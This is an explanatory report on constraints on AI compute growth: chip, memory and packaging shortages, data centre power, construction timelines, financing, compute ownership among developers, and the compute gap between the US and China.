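Money spent now will produce few extra chips before 2028. According to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, a factory takes two to three years to build, and developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching full production takes more than five years. TSMC expects one new 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan and one in Arizona to start volume production in 2027. Another in Taiwan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, which helps supply the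 next generation of AI chips but reduces the supply of older ones.

TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, and in October the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that its chairman, C.C. Wei, could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers were still raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) says advanced capacity was still short of demand in late November.

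Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips for other companies, and several American designers are talking to them. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip factory project called Terafab. Wei argues that none of these is a quick solution, because a designer needs about five years to adapt its chips to a new manufacturer's process, test them and wait for capacity. TSMC is discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC runs the factory.

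### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies placed beside the logic die. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. SK Hynix long led the market, but Bernstein analysts estimate that Samsung overtook it in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Korean outlet iNews24 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판*).

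The four chip designers used nearly all the HBM produced in the second half of 2025. By May 2026 all three suppliers had effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and its EUV machines.

In October, SK Hynix said it had effectively sold all the DRAM and HBM it could make through 2029, and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). These sales include orders still under negotiation. Signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years, cover just over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

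The company now expects the shortage to last until 2030. A year earlier, it had expected tight supply only through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *HBM Supply Shortage Expected to Continue Until 2027* (2025). The company attributes the shortage to the time needed to build factories and the growing difficulty of manufacturing. HBM takes more resources to make than ordinary memory, and finer circuits no longer add as much output as they used to, so supply doesn't rise in proportion to investment.

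Prices have risen sharply as a result. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year before, and its operating profit was 632% higher (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Operating profit was 80% of revenue. These figures imply that revenue rose to about 4.3 times its earlier level while operating costs rose to only about 1.6 times theirs, so most of the increase in revenue must have come from higher prices and a shift to more valuable products, not from larger volumes. The figures cover all of SK Hynix's memory and storage products, including those for phones and computers. TSMC says that rising component prices are hurting sales of cheaper consumer devices.

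Memory is the largest component cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that its share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the share for logic dies stayed at 13–14%. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for two-thirds of the increase, partly because each chip carries more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200. These estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they leave out most of the period in which SK Hynix's revenue quadrupled. If memory keeps getting more expensive, it will reduce the yearly gain in performance per dollar.

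Some customers have responded by using less memory per chip. According to press reports, Nvidia is replacing some stacks of 12 dies with stacks of 8. SK Hynix confirms that customers are making such changes and attributes them to the shortage. The same number of dies makes 50% more stacks of 8 than of 12, so the customer can build more accelerators. Newer dies that hold more data make up for much of the lost capacity.

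### Advanced packaging

About eight weeks before an AI chip ships, TSMC joins the logic die to its memory using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). CoWoS places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them, so finished dies and memory can't be made into an AI chip without CoWoS or a similar process.

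Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but capacity then grew much faster than at any other stage. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses outside estimates of 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase. The reliance on estimates may also explain why Epoch AI gives two different figures for the four designers' share, over 90% for 2025 in one account and 80–85% after the expansion in the other.

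TSMC's packaging capacity was short again by July 2026, when Wei said it was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a rival packaging method, Intel's EMIB-T, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy more wafers from TSMC.

Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. A wafer holds fewer large packages, so some of the new capacity will go toward larger packages rather than more packages. TSMC is allocating 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget, or roughly $6–13 billion, to packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items combined.

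### Server assembly

Manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Quanta and Wistron mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and build them into servers and racks, along with power supplies, cooling and network equipment. More companies can do this than any of the earlier steps. An assembly plant can also expand faster than a chip factory because it doesn't need lithography machines or extremely clean rooms.

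TSMC, SK Hynix and Epoch AI all place the main shortage earlier in the supply chain than rack assembly, but a single missing part can still hold up a rack of 72 expensive chips. Epoch AI calls racks and networking significant inputs but leaves them out of its component data, so there is no comparable estimate of how much rack and networking capacity AI uses.

### What Google's and Amazon's own chips change

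Google and Amazon design AI chips partly to avoid depending on Nvidia. Google works with the chip company Broadcom on its TPUs. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium, with help from companies such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

TPUs are now a substantial part of the supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power shipped in the quarter before. That would be about a quarter of the market if total quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the latest quarter makes up about a fifth of everything sold so far, so a total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 implies sales of about 4 million in that year's last quarter and about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026. The estimate is rough because sales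 haven't grown at a steady rate.

A company that designs its own AI chips doesn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin or wait for Nvidia to allocate chips to it. It can also sell computing power to other developers, such as Anthropic, giving them an alternative to Nvidia's chips. But Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use the same TSMC processes, packaging and three memory suppliers as Nvidia's. When HBM is sold out, each stack used in a TPU leaves one fewer for Nvidia. In-house designs therefore affect who gets chips and at what price much more than how many can be made. They can increase the total supply of computing power only if they get more useful work out of each wafer or stack of memory.

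Nvidia is still the largest buyer of scarce parts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% in late 2025.

### Which shortage binds now?

Suppliers disagree about what limits the supply of AI chips, and TSMC's answer has changed. In January 2026 it called its wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's summary of its earnings call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July it said packaging was limiting its customers. In May, Epoch AI pointed to memory and expected advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

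Memory is the most likely limit on the supply of AI chips in late 2026. Buyers are signing five-year contracts, offering to finance factories, paying several times the old prices and redesigning their products to use less memory. The evidence of a shortage is weaker for logic chips, but TSMC's prices would not show one as clearly, because the company chooses not to raise them fourfold or fivefold so that its customers can survive. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was about 68% in the second quarter, and Wei said he was jealous of the 86% at a memory company.

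The shortages of memory, logic dies and packaging are also connected. A customer can ease the memory shortage by spreading a fixed amount of memory over more accelerators, but this takes more logic dies and packaging, which makes the other two shortages worse. This helps explain why all three can look like the bottleneck at once.

Customers' orders may overstate the shortage. Buyers who expect to receive only part of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more than they need, so requests for twice SK Hynix's supply don't prove that customers would use twice as much. In July, TSMC's Wei said of customers' forecasts, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC checks construction and power at its customers' data centres, and SK Hynix takes deposits to make sure that plans turn into purchases.

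TSMC and SK Hynix are expanding more cautiously than their customers would like. In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). SK Hynix plans to build the shells of new factories early, then open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. This caution means the companies will avoid paying for idle factories if AI spending falls, but customers will wait longer for chips if it doesn't.

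## Can data centres be powered, built and paid for fast enough?

Developers cannot use AI chips until a data centre can power and cool them. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI, which tracks 99 AI data centres through satellite images, permits and other public records, estimates the site's capacity at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its computing equipment can draw about 1.25 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 0.8 gigawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

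### Why a site needs more power than its chips

Each chip has a rated power, the most it should draw. For Nvidia's GB200 system, Epoch AI estimates that the ordinary processors, storage and links inside each server multiply the chips' power by 1.53. Network switches and other machines outside the servers multiply it by a further 1.14. The result is the site's IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses then multiply it by 1.4 at peak, which gives the facility power:

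**1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.4**

The last factor varies with the climate and the type of cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, so their sites would need about 2.1 times their chips' rated power. Announcements don't always make clear whether a figure is for IT power or facility power, and the difference is large. Colossus 2's 1.25 gigawatts of IT power corresponds to about 1.7 gigawatts of facility power.

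Data centres use only 60–80% of their capacity on average, but their power supply has to cover the peak. Epoch AI calculates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State.

### Grid queues and gas turbines

Most of the largest sites are in the United States, where getting a new grid connection can take longer than building the data centre. In *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, Mercer (2026) writes that a data centre takes one to three years to build, while the grid infrastructure to power it takes five to fifteen. In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) argues that the country generates enough electricity but can't get it to the places that need it.

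The queues overstate the shortage. By September 2026, data centres had asked Oncor, the utility serving Dallas, for 293 gigawatts, almost nine times its system's record load. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) points out that these are requests for the right to use power, not actual demand. Texas now sorts large customers before studying their requests, and Oncor entered only 45 gigawatts into that process. The state's grid operator provisionally accepted 24 gigawatts as base load, of which 10 were already connected, and put the other 21 in a category for further study. An audit in December will check the information developers provided.

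Federal regulators are also trying to speed up grid connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to address five kinds of reform, with replies due in August, according to the law firm Linklaters. Even if the rules improve, the lines and substations still have to be built.

Developers in a hurry generate their own power rather than wait for a grid connection. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that xAI started up its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in September 2024, four months after the first mobile gas generators arrived. At the time, getting a grid connection took more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the grid region that covers much of the mid-Atlantic. Colossus 1 later got 300 megawatts from the grid, and xAI removed many of the turbines. The site also has batteries that can supply about 120 megawatts, but batteries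 of this kind run down after a few hours and can't replace a power plant.

Colossus 2 had no grid supply in May 2026. Its electricity came from about 59 gas turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, with a total capacity of 1.3 gigawatts. Mississippi's regulator exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year, but opponents argue that federal law doesn't allow this. The civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental groups sued in April. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

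Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a University of Tennessee analysis that found sharp rises in nitrogen dioxide near Colossus 1 after the turbines arrived. Residents elsewhere worry about their electricity bills. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Others blame the grid operator's faulty forecasts. Between 2020 and 2025, states with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the national average.

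Opposition can stop projects whether or not it is justified. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI and its partners plan to build one of their Stargate data centres, has banned any others. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment threaten even the best-known projects of big technology companies.

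The price of electricity is a much smaller obstacle, as it is for a single training run. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for a one-gigawatt site running at 70% of capacity costs about $490 million a year. Building and equipping the site costs more than $30 billion, or over $6 billion for each year of a five-year life. Doubling the price of power would therefore add only about 7% to the total, while leaving the chips idle for a year would waste a fifth of their working life. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites will use on-site gas for this reason, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), although the gas will probably make them more expensive.

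Data centres could also get connected sooner if they agreed to use less power when the grid is busiest. Ostrovsky reports that cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, or about 22 hours at full power, would free up 76 gigawatts of existing US capacity. That is about three-quarters of the 100 gigawatts that US AI data centres could need by 2030 on current trends. But training needs a steady supply, and Ostrovsky notes that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

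### How fast the largest sites are growing

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI:

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
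| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million |
| November 2027 (planned) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

The rate is uncertain because Epoch AI fitted it to ten records, each with its own margin of error. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates at random within those margins, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

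Power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The gap between the two rates implies that each watt supports about 40% more computing capacity every year, which matches the improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

Hyperion depends on that improvement continuing. Its projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents would run on about 1.6 gigawatts of IT power, which is nearly twice as much computing per watt as Colossus 2. If Meta filled it with today's chips, the same power would support only about 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

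The largest sites are already big enough for much larger training runs than any known today. At 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days, and Hyperion could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. However, owners often divide a site among several customers and uses. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2.

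### How the forecasts of 2025 are holding up

In April 2025, Epoch AI researchers extended the trends of the previous six years, in which the power needs and hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer had doubled annually. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025) quotes their projection that the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. The researchers thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money. They were less sure about the power, since 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses.

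If demand doubles each year to reach 9 gigawatts in June 2030, it will be about 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Colossus 2, at about 1.7 gigawatts, is roughly a year ahead of that path, but the lead may not last. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the most powerful that Epoch AI expects by mid-2028, would need about 2.7 gigawatts in total, which is only about three months ahead of the projected 2.25. Reaching 9 gigawatts by June 2030 would take a site more than three times as large, and the biggest power plant in the United States generates only about 7 gigawatts.

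A second forecast concerns the power used by a single training run. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the US electricity research institute EPRI wrote with Epoch AI, derives its growth from three trends:

**growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)**

Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year. The forecast assumes that each year efficiency improves by 33–52% and runs get 10–20% longer. At that rate of compute growth, and using the midpoints of both ranges, the power needed for a run grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. It had previously grown only 2.2-fold a year, partly because runs had been lengthening faster. Runs in 2025 used 100–150 megawatts, and the forecast is that they will use 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and more than 4 gigawatts by 2030.

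Known runs may be slightly behind that path. Even at the slower rate, power demand would grow from 150 megawatts in mid-2025 to almost 400 megawatts by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was trained on about 250,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 275 megawatts at 1.1 kilowatts each. But Nvidia's chief executive gave only a minimum number of chips, and other developers may have done larger, undisclosed runs.

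EPRI also estimated total US AI capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2025 and forecast more than 50 by 2030. The 2025 estimate now looks too low, since Epoch AI's later count of chips sold worldwide implies 30 gigawatts by the end of that year, with much of the demand in the United States. If it is, the country will probably reach 50 gigawatts well before 2030 unless growth slows.

### Two years from bare ground to a gigawatt

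Gigawatt sites "can be 2 years or less" in the making, as Epoch AI (2025) put it. New Carlisle took about that long, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*:

| Date | Stage | IT power | Estimated cost to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Land clearing begins | None | – |
| June 2025 | Buildings 1–7 running | 398 MW | $15.1 billion |
| December 2025 | Buildings 8–11 running | 626 MW | $23.7 billion |
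| March 2026 | Buildings 12–16 running | 910 MW | $34.5 billion |
| October 2026 | Buildings 17–18 running | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion |
| March 2028 (projected) | Buildings 19–32 running | 1,925 MW | $72.9 billion |

The first chips were running after 16 months, and facility power passed one gigawatt after 25. The extension is on a similar schedule. The air-quality permit application for buildings 19–32 is dated May 2026, when some foundations were already visible, and Epoch AI expects the buildings to be running 22 months later.

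Many of these dates are inferred from satellite images. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place. Capacity is also hard to judge from the images. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that 0.6 gigawatts were running at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, then corrected the figure to 0.3 six days later.

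SpaceXAI built Colossus 2 faster. It began clearing land in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had 946 megawatts of IT power by June 2026, less than 16 months later. The company started with an existing warehouse and brought in its own turbines, so it didn't have to wait for a new building or a grid connection. Most of the other Stargate sites are on a slower schedule. Their construction started between mid-2025 and early 2026 and is due to finish in late 2028.

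Even the fast projects have taken longer than planned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five sites likely to pass one gigawatt of facility power during 2026. New Carlisle passed that level about two months later than expected, and Colossus 2 about four months later. Abilene was due in July and had enough capacity by early November. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, due in May and March, each had less than 0.7 gigawatts of IT power in late November, so both were probably still below one gigawatt of facility power. Delays of a few months take up a noticeable part of a chip's working life, though they matter little for a building that will last for decades.

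### What a gigawatt costs

New Carlisle's 910 megawatts of IT power in March 2026 corresponded to about 1.09 gigawatts of facility power:

**$34.5 billion ÷ 1.09 gigawatts ≈ $32 billion per gigawatt**

Dividing by IT power instead gives $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, made up of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for buildings, electrical equipment, cooling, labour and land. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from measuring power at different points.

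Epoch AI evidently estimates each site's cost by applying a standard rate to its power, so New Carlisle's figure is not based on Amazon's accounts. Every stage in the table above works out to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and so do the estimates for Colossus 2, which uses different chips. New Carlisle may have cost less than this estimate, because the price of Amazon's own chips doesn't include Nvidia's profit margin.

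At $32 billion per gigawatt, a 9-gigawatt site would cost nearly $290 billion. The 2025 projection of $200 billion is lower mainly because it seems to cover only the hardware.

### Who is paying

Developers mostly rent their computing capacity, and their bills are growing quickly. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, more than 20 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, but its compute spending is tripling each year, which is slower growth than Anthropic's.

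Data centre owners spend more because they pay for the equipment in advance. Hyperscalers' capital spending, the money they put into long-lived assets, passed $370 billion in 2025. Epoch AI now puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If all of it went into sites like New Carlisle, it would buy about 31 gigawatts of capacity a year, as much power as all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need.

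Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for data centres from their own profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. Investment in computing infrastructure had already doubled as a share of US GDP, reaching 1.4% in the first quarter.

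### Will lenders keep lending?

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, using Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans for the chips and buildings, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

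To finance the chips, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee.

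The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part of the debt and 8.5% on the part without a guarantee. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year, although some of it is because guaranteed lenders also get repaid first.

The buildings have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power for the data centre company Fluidstack, which will supply Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent. Lenders to one of the sites, Lake Mariner, still charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays.

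This is good evidence that lenders will finance a fast-growing developer, but it comes from one company with two strong backers. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same model for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028, which could mean up to $700 billion in loans at the first deal's price. Each guarantee would also add to Broadcom's risk. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would have to cover its customers' losses just as its own chip sales dropped.

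Whether a developer can afford its lease payments depends on its revenue. If five years of payments must repay the full $34.5 billion, Anthropic owes almost $7 billion a year before interest. That was more than three-quarters of its annual revenue rate at the end of 2025, but about 15% of the $47 billion rate it had reached by May 2026. Payments that a developer would find easy if its revenue grew as planned could put it in serious trouble if revenue stalled.

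Developers also have to commit before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) says that too much capacity erodes profit margins, while too little drives customers to competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic had too little, and paying customers faced outages and usage limits. Some contracts pass the risk of excess capacity to the site's owner. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the two Colossus sites, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

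Unlike Epoch AI, The Information calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data centre demand by 2030, which would take almost $7 trillion in investment. It makes this claim when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing power and don't have a hyperscaler's profits to draw on. Capital may well be the tightest limit for such companies. At the current rate, the industry as a whole would take about seven years to spend $7 trillion, so investment would have to keep rising to reach that total by 2030.

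For now, Epoch AI has the better case, because money has been available for sites that are still waiting for power, chips or finished buildings. If lenders lost confidence and lending fell next year, this would mainly reduce the capacity available from 2029, because sites due to open in 2027 and 2028 are already under construction and many have their financing in place.

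## Who controls the compute, and what does that mean for everyone else?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the chips they use, mostly from hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Owners and users

Google owns the most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its stock at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of those come from its own TPUs. If the world total is about 20 million, the other four hyperscalers have about 9 million between them. Chinese companies own just over 5%. The rest belongs to SpaceXAI, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and many businesses that buy chips for their own use.

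When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* counts them as the cloud company's. Use therefore needs a separate estimate, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
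| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of the computing power sold by then, but some of those chips were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share would be 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch AI concluded from slightly earlier figures that the share was probably under half, which still holds unless installation is slow. These estimates leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including them would add roughly a quarter to both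 OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals and raise the 38% to about 43%.

The rest of the world's AI chips serve smaller developers, run open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), generate images and video, and select the posts and advertisements people see online. This last use is why the intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are so wide. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. By outside estimates, Meta used about half its chips for frontier AI and half for recommendations in mid-2025. DeepMind may have had less computing power than OpenAI, even though Google owned nearly three times as much as OpenAI used.

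Because Google owns its chips, it can move some from its other businesses to DeepMind, while OpenAI has to find a company willing to rent it more.

Use of compute is becoming more concentrated too. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's total, and their computing power quadruples each year while the total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years.

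### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic described the risks of renting compute in its October 2026 prospectus for its share sale. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, invest in it and buy its products. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company warned these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn enough about its business to inform their own strategies.

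Anthropic's largest recent deal is with another competitor, SpaceX. In May 2026, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it was limiting paying customers' usage. That month it announced that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. These are equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, or a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic doubled some of its usage limits the same day it announced the deal.

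SpaceX trains the Grok models, so renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic helped a rival. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that it had already moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a less flattering explanation from Bloomberg, that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Both explanations could be true. SpaceX kept Colossus 2, the better site, for itself, and its prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, said that Grok 5 was being trained there.

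The terms have changed since. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what the two companies told US regulators:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, under two agreements |
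| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

If either side used the 90-day exit, Anthropic would find it harder to recover than SpaceX would. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because frontier compute was scarce. Anthropic would be looking for a replacement in that same market, and a new gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

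SpaceX would also lose a lot of money. One customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. If so, roughly half of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter went to a single competitor.

Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence in two ways. It has spent years on software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so that it can switch suppliers more easily. It has also begun leasing data centres that partners will build and manage for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The rent is due whether or not customer demand continues, so the leases replace one risk with another. Forlini puts Anthropic's total commitments for future compute and infrastructure at $542–567 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its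 second-quarter 2026 rate. Google and Amazon are also among the largest sources of potential financing, so Anthropic will still depend on them to some extent.

### The gap between the United States and China

At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or about a million H100-equivalents, which was less than OpenAI alone was using.

Since 2022, US export controls have restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with weaker chips for the Chinese market, such as the H800 and H20. When the US government tightened the rules on the H20 as well, official sales paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

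*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. It also gets less computing power from each gigabyte because it has to use older manufacturing processes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly 3-fold in 2026 to 9-fold in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

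In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on each roof, worked out how much heat these could remove, and from that inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. They used blurred fan blades to identify which buildings were running. They assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with whatever chips it was selling about four months earlier.

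Horinger is estimated to have about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put this at 7% of Colossus 2, but it is closer to 5% using Epoch AI's latest figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's IT power at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 kilowatts at Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, which helps Huawei meet this higher power requirement.

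Horinger is still big enough for a frontier training run. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would complete about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, as much as Grok 4 took. DeepSeek also reportedly wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at one site, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building implies that each chip is worth about half an H100, so DeepSeek's cluster would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents. China's compute shortage therefore limits how many frontier runs its companies can do, and how many experiments and customers they can support, more than whether they can do a frontier run at all.

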